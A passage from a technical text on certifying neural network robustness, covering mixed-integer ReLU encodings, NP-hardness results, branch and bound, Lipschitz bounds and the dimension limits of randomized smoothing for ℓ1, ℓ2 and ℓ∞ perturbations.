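For the example network at radius 0.2, every over-approximation in the previous section gave a lower bound on y of 0.3 or less, although the true minimum is 0.4. Complete verifiers can close this kind of gap. Some encode the network and the input region as one optimisation problem and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Others split the problem into cases until simple bounds are enough to decide each one.

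### Writing the region for a solver

A solver takes variables, constraints on them and a quantity to minimise or maximise. If the constraints and the quantity are linear, the problem is a linear program, which solvers can usually handle quickly even with thousands of variables. If some variables must also be whole numbers, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program, and every known general method can take exponential time.

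With δ = x − x₀, the three norms produce these constraints:

| Norm | Extra variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | None | x₀ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x₀ᵢ + ε for every i |
| ℓ1 | t₁, …, tₙ | −tᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i, and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ ε |
| ℓ2 | None | δ₁² + … + δₙ² ≤ ε² |

The box is the simplest region to write. The ℓ1 constraints are the same as in a star set, where each tᵢ is at least |δᵢ|, so limiting the sum of the tᵢ also limits the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 constraint is quadratic, so the solver must support quadratic constraints. Clipping to valid brightness values adds 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 in all three cases and requires none of the special algorithms used earlier for clipped balls.

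The most direct formulation of a constraint isn't always the fastest to solve. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) found in preliminary tests that the ℓ2 constraint worked better when they added variables uᵢ ≥ |δᵢ| and required u₁² + … + uₙ² ≤ ε².

A solver can also search for the nearest misclassified input instead of checking a fixed radius, which moves the norm from the constraints to the objective. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) minimise a single variable that is at least every |δᵢ| for ℓ∞, the sum of variables tᵢ ≥ |δᵢ| for ℓ1, and the sum of the δᵢ² for ℓ2. The whole-number variables in these problems come from the network, since none of the three norms requires one.

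### A binary variable for each unstable ReLU

Let z be the input of a ReLU, h its output, and l and u known bounds on z with l < 0 < u. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The second and fourth inequalities force h = z when a = 1, and the first and third force h = 0 when a = 0. The encoding is therefore exact, and a indicates whether the neuron is on.

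Solvers usually start by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program. This relaxed program allows exactly the points in the triangle relaxation from the previous section. In the example at radius 0.2, where z = x₁ − x₂, the minimum of y is therefore 0.3, the same as with the single star, and it occurs at a = 0.5. A real neuron is either off (a = 0) or on (a = 1), so the solver has to consider the two cases separately.

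The bounds l and u appear in the inequalities, so looser bounds can weaken the relaxation. If the only known bounds on z were −1 and 1, the encoding would still be exact, but the relaxed minimum of y would fall from 0.3 to 0. Tight bounds also reduce the number of binary variables, because a ReLU known to be stable, such as the other one in the example, needs none.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute bounds before the main search. They use interval arithmetic first, and solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. The first layer needs no linear programs, because interval bounds are exact there when the input region is a box.

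In networks trained for robustness, this preparation settles most of the neurons. The table gives averages over test images for four networks, each trained for the radius shown:

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | ReLUs | Possibly unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 0.2 | 4,804 | 116 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 |
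| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 |

The low counts of possibly unstable neurons depend on the training. For a digit network trained at radius 0.1, the count rose sharply once the radius passed 0.102. The time per image also depends on the weights. In a different digit network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest quarter of the last layer's to zero. The average time per image fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the test error barely changed.

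### Minimum distortions in several norms

The minimum adversarial distortion is the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified input. Tjeng and colleagues computed it in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for two small digit classifiers, one with two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and one with three. For each image, their program returned a misclassified input and a proof that no closer one existed. Under ℓ∞, the program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, the leading complete verifier at the time. The exact distances were well above the best lower bounds from incomplete methods, and the gap was larger for the deeper network.

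Earlier complete verifiers had handled digit classifiers with at most 200 units, and the new program handled more than 4,000. It also produced the first exact figure for the share of test digits on which a network is robust at ℓ∞ radius 0.1.

In another experiment, Tjeng and colleagues measured minimum ℓ1 distances for ten digits, one of each kind, pushing each towards all nine wrong labels. That gave 90 problems for each of two networks:

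| | Network N₁ | Network N₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ℓ1 distance | 7.36 | 7.74 |
| Smallest and largest distance | 0.40 and 38.4 | 1.13 and 16.4 |
| Median time | 17 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Longest time | 1 hour | 11 hours |

An ℓ1 distance of 7.4 equals turning a little over seven pixels from white to black, or changing all 784 pixels by about 0.0094 each. Limiting the search to blurred versions of the image cut the median time for N₂ to 4.9 seconds. A blur has 24 free parameters instead of 784. Each blurred pixel also lies between the lightest and darkest pixels in its neighbourhood, which gives the solver tight bounds from the start.

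Finding a minimum distance can be harder than checking a fixed region, because there is no small region from which to derive the bounds l and u. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that minimum ℓ1 distances were considerably harder to compute than worst cases within a limited region, and were manageable only for the smaller digit networks.

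### Timing three norms on binarized networks

Kim and Luedtke study binarized networks, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden neurons output only "on" or "off". This makes the networks suitable for small devices. Kim and Luedtke also restrict pixel values to multiples of 1/255, so each region contains only storable images.

One comparison covers a basic integer program and two improved versions. The basic program has one binary variable per hidden neuron and lets the solver choose the wrong class. The first improved version fixes every neuron that can be shown to give the same output throughout the region. The second also adds inequalities for pairs of neurons, such as a rule that two neurons can't both be on.

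The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests used ten images and a digit network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. The search for the largest radius the program could verify covered six radii per image, with an hour allowed per attempt. The ℓ1 column gives results for the same network from the main experiments.

| Program | Mean verified radius, ℓ1 | Mean verified radius, ℓ2 | Mean verified radius, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
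| Basic | 6.35 | 0.051 | 0.026 |
| With fixed neurons | 6.55 | 0.247 | 0.025 |
| With fixed neurons and pair inequalities | 7.35 | 0.312 | 0.032 |

The basic program's ℓ2 result reflects a weakness of the solver more than of the network. With 784 inputs, an ℓ1 ball of radius 6.35 contains the ℓ2 ball of radius 6.35/28, or about 0.227. If both experiments used the same ten images, the ℓ1 proofs implied an average ℓ2 radius more than four times the 0.051 that the program verified directly.

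The running times follow the same pattern:

| Program | Time, ℓ2 | Solved, ℓ2 | Time, ℓ∞ | Solved, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,216 s | 12 of 22 | 99 s | 38 of 49 |
| With fixed neurons | 9 s | 22 of 22 | 101 s | 37 of 49 |
| With fixed neurons and pair inequalities | 10 s | 22 of 22 | 45 s | 44 of 49 |

These times are a type of geometric mean, and unsolved problems count as taking the full time limit. The search chose different radii for each norm, so the times don't show which norm is easier. Comparisons within a column are fairer. Fixing neurons made solving the ℓ2 problems about 130 times faster but didn't help with ℓ∞.

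The dual norm may explain this. If clipping is ignored, the input to a first-layer neuron with 784 non-zero weights can move by 28ε in an ℓ2 ball and by 784ε in a box. At the radii verified with fixed neurons, these movements are about 7 and 20. More neurons can therefore switch on or off within the box, so fewer can be fixed.

### NP-completeness

Some verification problems are likely to stay slow whichever solver is used. A problem belongs to the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In verification, the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the proposed solution can be the counterexample itself only if there is a limit on how long the written form of its real numbers can be, as Sälzer and Lange (2021) point out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest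 Neural Networks*.

It is easier to propose which ReLUs are on. Fixing that pattern makes the network linear, so a linear program can determine whether any input in the box has this pattern and a bad output. The same approach works for an ℓ1 ball and, with a convex quadratic program, for an ℓ2 ball.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. In the paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues presented a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the inputs and outputs. Sälzer and Lange later showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and simple specifications.

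Their proof encodes 3SAT as a neural network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies a size bound that was missing from an earlier argument. It also shows that the reachability problem stays in NP for any piecewise-linear activation function and is NP-hard even if every activation is a ReLU.

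These results concern the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to verify. For one digit network trained at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, the solver used by Tjeng and colleagues settled more than 95% of the test images without splitting on any binary variables.

### How much of the difficulty comes from the norm

Convex functions help separate the effect of the region's shape from the network's. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. Such a function therefore reaches its maximum over a line segment at an endpoint, and over a polytope at a vertex.

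A ReLU of a weighted sum is convex, and so is a sum of such terms with positive weights. Suppose the rival class's score minus the correct class's score is a sum of this kind plus a constant. This difference is then convex, so its maximum over an ℓ1 ball or a box is at a vertex, and the network is robust if the difference is below zero at every vertex. An unclipped ℓ1 ball has 2n vertices, each with one coordinate changed by ε up or down, so checking a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 runs of the network. A box has 2ⁿ vertices, or 2³⁰⁷² for the same image.

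A cleverer method might avoid checking every corner of the box, but it is unlikely to be fast on all such networks. To see why, consider the maximum cut problem. Given some points with lines connecting certain pairs, it asks for a division of the points into two groups with as many lines as possible running between the groups. This is a classic NP-hard problem. Give each point i a coordinate xᵢ between −1 and 1, and let

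f(x) = the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all connected pairs i, j.

Finding the exact maximum of a ReLU network's output over a box is NP-hard, because the maximum cut problem can be reduced to it. Given a graph, let f(x) be the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over its edges, where each vertex has a coordinate between −1 and 1. A network with one hidden layer can compute f, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Because f is convex, it reaches its maximum over the box at a corner, where every coordinate is 1 or −1. The signs divide the vertices into two groups. Each edge between the groups adds 2 to f and every other edge adds 0, so the maximum of f is twice the size of the maximum cut.

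Over the ℓ1 ball of radius 1, the same function is easy to maximise. At a vertex of the ball, only one coordinate is non-zero, and f equals the number of lines that meet at the corresponding point. The maximum is therefore the largest number of lines that meet at any one point. For three points that are all connected, it is 2, compared with 4 over the box.

Clipping can remove this advantage. If a 784-pixel image has only pure black and white pixels and the ℓ1 radius is 7, any seven pixels can flip completely. Each of the roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose those seven pixels gives a vertex of the clipped region.

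The Euclidean ball has infinitely many extreme points because its whole surface is curved, but maximizing f over it is easy when (xᵢ − xⱼ)² replaces |xᵢ − xⱼ|, which makes f quadratic. The maximum over the ball of radius 1 is then the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which standard algorithms quickly approximate to any precision. Over the box, each line between the groups now contributes 4, so the maximum is four times the maximum cut and is still NP-hard to find. With three connected points, the maximum is 3 over the ball and 8 over the box.

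This advantage disappears for ReLU networks, even with one hidden layer. Such a network can compute the sum |a₁·x| + … + |aₘ·x|, where each aⱼ is a list of weights. Once the sign of each term is fixed, the sum becomes linear, and its maximum over the unit ball is the length of ±a₁ ± … ± aₘ. The verifier still has to find the best of 2ᵐ combinations of signs, which now come from the neurons rather than the corners of the region. For suitable weights, the square of this maximum is again four times the value of a maximum cut.

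The ℓ1 ball's easy case depends on convexity, which a network can lose as soon as it has negative weights after a ReLU. One extra layer is enough to make the ball as difficult as a box. Let c = ε/n, and let the new layer compute

ReLU(δᵢ + c) − ReLU(δᵢ − c) − c

for each input change δᵢ. This leaves δᵢ unchanged between −c and c, and moves any other value to the nearer of these limits. The small box of half-width c lies entirely inside the ℓ1 ball of radius ε, so the layer turns the ball into exactly that box. Verifying the extended network over the ball is therefore the same problem as verifying the original network over the box. With c = ε/√n, the construction also works for the Euclidean ball. In the worst case, then, neither norm makes deeper ReLU networks easier to verify than a box does.

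### Splitting the input region

Branch and bound is the usual way to organise an exact search. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It keeps splitting the parts where the property remains unproved until none are left or it finds a counterexample. Mixed-integer solvers work this way too, by setting a binary variable to 0 in one part and 1 in the other.

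A box can be split by cutting one input's interval in two, as in the previous section. Each half is also a box, so the same bounding method applies unchanged. Half of a Euclidean or ℓ1 ball is not a ball of the same kind, so the plain dual-norm formula no longer gives exact bounds for the pieces.

In the example at radius 0.2, where linear bounds on the whole box give 0.3, the result of a single cut depends on the input:

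| Cut | Bound on the lower half | Bound on the upper half | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ at 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| x₂ at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.4 |

Cutting x₂ gives the exact answer at once. In its lower half, x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so the unstable ReLU becomes stable.

Input splitting works well when a network has few inputs. Twenty rounds of halving every box produce about a million boxes. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, this can reduce each side of a box to a sixteenth of its original width. For a CIFAR-10 image, it would halve at most 20 of the 3,072 input intervals in each box. The range of a first-layer neuron that weights all inputs equally would then shrink by about 0.3%.

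### Splitting on the sign of a ReLU

For images, splitting on the sign of an unstable neuron's input z usually makes more sense. The ReLU is then linear in each part and no longer needs an enclosure.

In the example at radius 0.2, splitting on z = x₁ − x₂ gives the same two cases as the exact star sets: y = 2x₂ for z ≥ 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ for z ≤ 0. On the square, the first formula is at least 0.4 and the second at least 0.6. The smaller bound, 0.4, is the exact minimum, reached at (0.4, 0.2), so one split removes the entire error.

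The bound of 0.6 is still loose, because it too comes from the corner (0.4, 0.2), where z is positive. A linear program can include the condition z ≤ 0 directly. Linear bound propagation can include it by adding a multiple of z to the bound. Wherever z ≤ 0, and for any β ≥ 0,

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 2x₁, which is at least 0.8 on the square. This bound is the exact minimum for that part. Although the part is a triangle, the verifier can again use the dual norm over the original box.

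Splitting on a neuron works the same way for the ℓ2 disc and the ℓ1 diamond as it does for the box. For the disc of radius 0.2, where linear bounds gave 0.387, the same split gives 0.4. For the diamond, x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0 to 0.4, so the neuron is stable and no split is needed. The norm can therefore affect the number of splits.

The number of cases can still double with each unstable neuron, so even the 116 unstable neurons in the first row of the earlier table would produce far too many cases to list. Branch and bound is practical only when most branches end early. In the tests by Tjeng and colleagues, the search solved an average of about 16 linear programs for the digit network trained at radius 0.2, and 7,105 for the hardest image.

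### The leading tools in 2026

Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in the ranking of the 2026 verification competition. α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs). Its developers describe three main parts:

- α-CROWN supplies linear bounds with the optimised slopes mentioned earlier.
- β-CROWN includes the conditions from each split in the linear bounds, which is the purpose of β in the example.
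- Cutting-plane methods add further inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values.

For smaller networks, the tool also uses a mixed-integer program, with α-CROWN supplying the bounds on each neuron. These linear bounds are looser than those from a full linear program but much faster to compute, so the verifier can examine more cases.

The ranking also reflects hardware and how many benchmarks each tool entered. Teams chose between machines of equal cost, and the top eight tools all ran on the same type of GPU machine. The three tools that ran without a GPU came ninth, eleventh and twelfth, although two GPU tools also finished in the bottom four. The final score is the sum of a tool's scores on all benchmarks, each scaled so that the best tool receives 100, and α,β-CROWN entered every benchmark. Its first place is good evidence for the tool as a whole, but doesn't show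 how much each technique contributed.

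## Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing, which suit the Euclidean norm

The methods described so far either follow the input region through the network or pass the problem to a solver. Another approach bounds how fast the class scores can change as the input changes. If the scores change slowly and the correct class leads by a large margin, no nearby input can change the predicted class. These bounds are easiest to obtain in the Euclidean norm, and converting them into certificates for a box makes them much weaker when the inputs are images.

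### A radius from the score margin

A function is L-Lipschitz in a given norm if changing its input by δ never changes its value by more than L‖δ‖. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the correct class's margin over each rival is L-Lipschitz, and the smallest margin at x₀ is m. A change δ can lower a margin by at most L‖δ‖, so the answer stays correct for every δ with norm less than m/L.

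For a linear classifier with two classes, m/L is the exact robust radius given earlier. A network's slope varies, and L must be at least the steepest slope anywhere, even far from x₀, so m/L is usually smaller than the true robust radius.

In the small example network, the gradient of y is (0, 2) where both ReLUs are on, (1, 1) where only the first is on, (−1, 1) where only the second is on, and zero where both are off. The largest ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of these gradients are both 2, so y has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in both the Euclidean and the infinity norm. At the original input y is 0.8, and it must stay above 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15 in either norm. This happens to be the true radius, because y falls to 0.5 at (0.6, 0.25).

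### Multiplying the norms of the layers

Large networks have too many gradients to list, but an upper bound on L is easy to compute by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is at most 1.

In the Euclidean norm, a layer's stretching factor is its spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix. In the infinity norm, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The example network gives:

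| Norm | First layer | Last layer | Product | True constant | Radius from the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √2 | √2 | 2 | 2 | 0.15 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.075 |

The ℓ2 product is exact here because the first layer only rotates and reflects the plane and stretches it by √2. Rotations preserve Euclidean length, but in n dimensions they can increase a vector's ℓ∞ norm by a factor of up to √n. The ℓ∞ product includes the worst-case increase at every layer, so it has the same dependency problem as interval bounds.

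The gap grows with width and depth. In the earlier network with three linear layers of 100 neurons and random weights of 0.1 and −0.1, each layer has an ℓ∞ norm of 10, so the product is 1,000, although the true constant is about 10. The spectral norms are about 2 each, so their product is about 8, compared with a true constant of about 3.

Even ℓ2 products are often too loose for trained networks, because successive layers seldom stretch the same direction most and the product ignores ReLUs that are off. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes such global bounds as very loose on expressive networks, and Entesari and Fazlyab call the original spectral bound highly conservative. Later methods get tighter results with more computation, either by bounding the slope only near x₀ or by computing L with semidefinite programming, a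 more general form of linear programming.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by building a new classifier whose rate of change they know in advance. They take any base classifier, usually a neural network, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input. The new, smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to assign to the noisy input.

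Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates them:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input, and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies, and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count, compute a number p that the true probability of the class exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
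4. If p is above ½, return the class and the Euclidean radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2 for p = 0.977. The full theorem also uses an upper bound p′ on the probability of the runner-up class and gives the radius ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)), which simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p) when p′ = 1 − p.

To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues find the worst possible base classifier that returns the right class with probability p under the noise around x₀. For a change δ, this classifier splits the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x₀. Adding δ to the input moves the centre of the noisy copies towards this boundary. The right class keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, at ‖δ‖₂ = σΦ⁻¹(p). The direction of δ doesn't matter because the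 Gaussian noise is the same in all directions.

Randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. If p(x) is the probability that the base classifier returns a given class when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm for any base classifier, where Φ is the standard normal CDF. This function is positive exactly when p(x) > 1/2, so it serves as the margin, and dividing it by the Lipschitz constant 1/σ gives the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p(x)).

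The full theorem's radius cannot be improved without further information about the base classifier. For every longer change, there is a base classifier with the same class probabilities for which the answer differs. The set of changes that the method can certify is therefore exactly a Euclidean ball.

Unlike the certificates in the earlier sections, a smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the underlying network, and it can be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.1% per certificate at these settings. However, smoothing works with networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues certified a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 in 15 seconds per image, and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in 110 seconds per image. They trained the base classifiers on noisy images, since an ordinary network may fail on them.

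### What a Euclidean radius is worth in a box

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the base classifier labels 97,900 of the 100,000 noisy copies "cat". The 99.9% lower confidence bound is p ≈ 0.9776, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.0, and the certified Euclidean radius is 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.5.

A Euclidean ball of radius R in n dimensions contains a box of radius R/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.5 contains a box of radius 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Covering the common box radius of 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74.

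With σ = 0.25, the procedure cannot certify a radius of 1.74. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, p is about 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, or 0.95. With σ = 0.5, the limit rises to 1.91, but the base classifier would have to be right on about 99.98% of the noisy copies to reach 1.74. With σ = 1, about 96% would be enough, but the standard deviation of the noise would equal the difference between black and white.

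ImageNet inputs have 150,528 entries, so there the division is by 388. The table converts the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues report, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Radius of the largest box inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 1.31/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 1.97/255 |

In the first two rows, the box around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image. The Euclidean certificates are still meaningful, since a radius of 1 allows one entry to change from black to white.

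Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images should tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so a classifier could in principle use four times the σ on the larger image. The Euclidean radius would then be four times as large, which would cancel the extra division by √16. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that certified ℓ2 radii have in practice been similar on small and large images.

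### Three limits from 2020

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms, and they were right about ℓ1. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) drew noise uniformly from a cube and certified 55% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. For ℓ∞, three papers from the same year found obstacles that no choice of noise removes.

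Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, calculate how much noise is necessary. They assume that the noise guarantees an ℓp radius of ε for every possible base classifier, whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than γ in probability. For p above 2, the noise variance in at least 99% of the entries must then be at least of order

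n^(1−2/p) × ε²(1 − γ)/γ².

For ℓ∞ the exponent is 1, so the variance grows as n and the standard deviation as √n. The guarantee can hold for every base classifier only if the noise around x₀ is hard to distinguish from the noise around any other point in the region. A box has far corners in at least n/2 mutually perpendicular directions, so the noise has to be large in all of them.

The inequality that Blum and colleagues prove has mild constants. For a radius of 8/255 and γ = 0.5, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, it requires a typical noise level of only 0.09 on CIFAR-10 but 0.61 on ImageNet, which is enough to hide much of the picture.

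Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) instead fix the noise level and bound the radius in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They assume every entry receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution. For p above 2, the largest ℓp radius that such noise can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/2−1/p), which is 1/√n for ℓ∞.

Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all n entries. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each entry partly cancels in the sum, leaving a standard deviation of σ√n. Increasing every entry by ε increases the sum by εn, which outweighs the noise once ε is more than a few times σ/√n.

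For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their general bound limits the ℓ∞ radius that any such noise can certify to 8.1/255. Gaussian noise already certifies 2.7/255, so no alternative could improve on it by more than a factor of three. Uniform noise from a cube, which works very well for ℓ1, does far worse than Gaussian noise here. It cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius above 2√3σ/n, about 0.07/255 in this case, however confident the base classifier is.

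Yang and colleagues prove the most general of the three limits, since they let the noise distribution vary arbitrarily from one input to another. They require only that smoothing remains useful, meaning that for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier can still tell the noisy versions apart. Under this condition, a certificate that uses only class probabilities cannot give useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius above the order of 1/√n. The same theorem limits ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii to a constant that does not grow with n.

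The argument treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions. If n entries each change by 1, up or down at random, the total change still has an ℓ∞ size of 1. But when n shifts of a distribution combine with random signs, the total typically grows at least in proportion to √n. The map therefore cannot preserve distances, and the same factor of √n appears in the radius.

Yang and colleagues also derive the best noise shape for inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right. For the ℓ∞ ball, this shape is a zonotope with one generator for each corner direction of the box. It is a rhombus in two dimensions, but for images it is too complex to sample from. In high dimensions a sphere is nearly as good, and in their CIFAR-10 tests spherical noise certified more ℓ∞ robustness than cubical noise. Using Gaussian noise to certify an ℓ2 radius and dividing that radius by √n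 is therefore close to the best that this type of smoothing can do for a box. Blum and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2021 theorem by Wu and colleagues that bounds the ℓ2 radius by 5/√n times a typical length of the noise vector. A Gaussian noise vector has length about σ√n, so for Gaussian noise the bound is roughly 5σ at any image size. The bound shrinks with n, and so extends the problem to the Euclidean norm, only if the total length of the noise stays fixed.

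### Certificates that use more information

All three limits apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same class probabilities. They don't show that any particular smoothed classifier fails inside a box. A certificate that uses more information about the base classifier can rule out the worst cases and may prove a larger radius.

Li and colleagues collect this information by sampling from a second noise distribution, usually one restricted to shorter noise vectors. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian noise vector is about 55σ long. In the earlier example, the flat boundary of the worst-case classifier was only 2σ from the input. If the base classifier is also right on nearly all noise vectors shorter than 55σ, it cannot have such a boundary, because the boundary would cut off part of the ball that these vectors fill.

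Their theorem assumes that the base classifier makes no errors within a ball that contains a fixed share of the Gaussian noise. For large enough n and a suitable pair of distributions, the method then certifies a Euclidean radius of at least 0.02σ√n. Dividing by √n gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as images get larger. This guaranteed radius is small, about 2.6/255 when σ = 0.5. In experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, double sampling consistently certified larger ℓ2 radii than the standard method. Li and colleagues claim only that it "may be able to" overcome the dimension problem.

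Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that these limits come from the certificates, not from smoothing. They separate the noise that defines the smoothed classifier from the noise used to study the base classifier. Adding more of the second kind does not reduce accuracy, because it is not used to make predictions.

They also tested how often the standard certificate is too low, using three CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues had trained with uniform noise from a ball. When they enlarged the ball slightly, the probability of the correct class rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the standard certificate must underestimate the smoothed classifier's robustness at those images. A certificate that uses enough noise distributions can come as close as desired to the true value, but in the general proof the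 number needed grows exponentially with n. Prior knowledge about the decision boundary can reduce that number.

Such methods remain hard to use on real images. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier one that computes many additional statistics of the base classifier and is 100 times slower than methods that use only class probabilities. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, a 2023 review, found thorough theoretical work on the dimension problem but little work on solving it.

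### Networks built from ℓ∞ distances

Another option is to change the network so that the product of layer constants is small in the infinity norm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replace the weighted sum and the ReLU with a single operation:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

Each neuron stores a point w and a constant b, and outputs b plus the ℓ∞ distance from its input to w. With w = (0.2, 0.9), b = 0 and the input (0.6, 0.4), the differences are 0.4 and −0.5, so the output is 0.5.

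By the triangle inequality, moving the input by an ℓ∞ distance of ε changes this output by at most ε. This holds for every neuron in a layer, so the layer's output, which is the next layer's input, also moves by an ℓ∞ distance of at most ε. The network is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the infinity norm, whatever its depth and width. The argument fails for Euclidean distances, because n neuron outputs that each change by at most ε can together move a Euclidean distance of ε√n.

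In the worst case, the top score falls by ε while the runner-up rises by ε, so the certified radius is half the margin. A certificate at 8/255 requires a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063, and takes only one run of the network. Zhang and colleagues also prove that these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired, so using ℓ∞ distances doesn't restrict what they can approximate beyond the limit on slope.

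Training is harder, because only the coordinate with the largest difference affects a neuron's output and most gradient entries are zero. Zhang and colleagues used ℓp distances during training, which have a non-zero gradient in nearly every coordinate. They then reached the following certified accuracies with a small conventional network on top of the distance layers:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy |
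|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 93.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 0.1 | 79.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.42% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) | 1/255 | 16.31% |

The best earlier CIFAR-10 result they cite was 33.38%. On TinyImageNet, their network narrowly beat a conventional one 33 times as large. These results were records in early 2021 but are not current. Later that year, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) kept the same neurons and half-margin certificate and looked for further gains in robustness.

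### Taylor bounds and the cost of conversion

Entesari and Fazlyab also start from Euclidean quantities, but they use more local information than a single Lipschitz constant. Their 2026 method applies to networks with smooth activations, such as tanh, and bounds a scalar output f from above. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε around x₀, it computes three bounds:

- f(x₀) + Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f.
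- f(x₀) + ‖g‖₂ε + ½L₁ε², where g is the gradient at x₀ and L₁ limits how fast the gradient can change.
- f(x₀) + ‖g‖₂ε + ½λε² + ⅙L₂ε³, where λ is the largest upward curvature at x₀ (zero if f curves downwards in every direction) and L₂ limits how fast the curvature can change.

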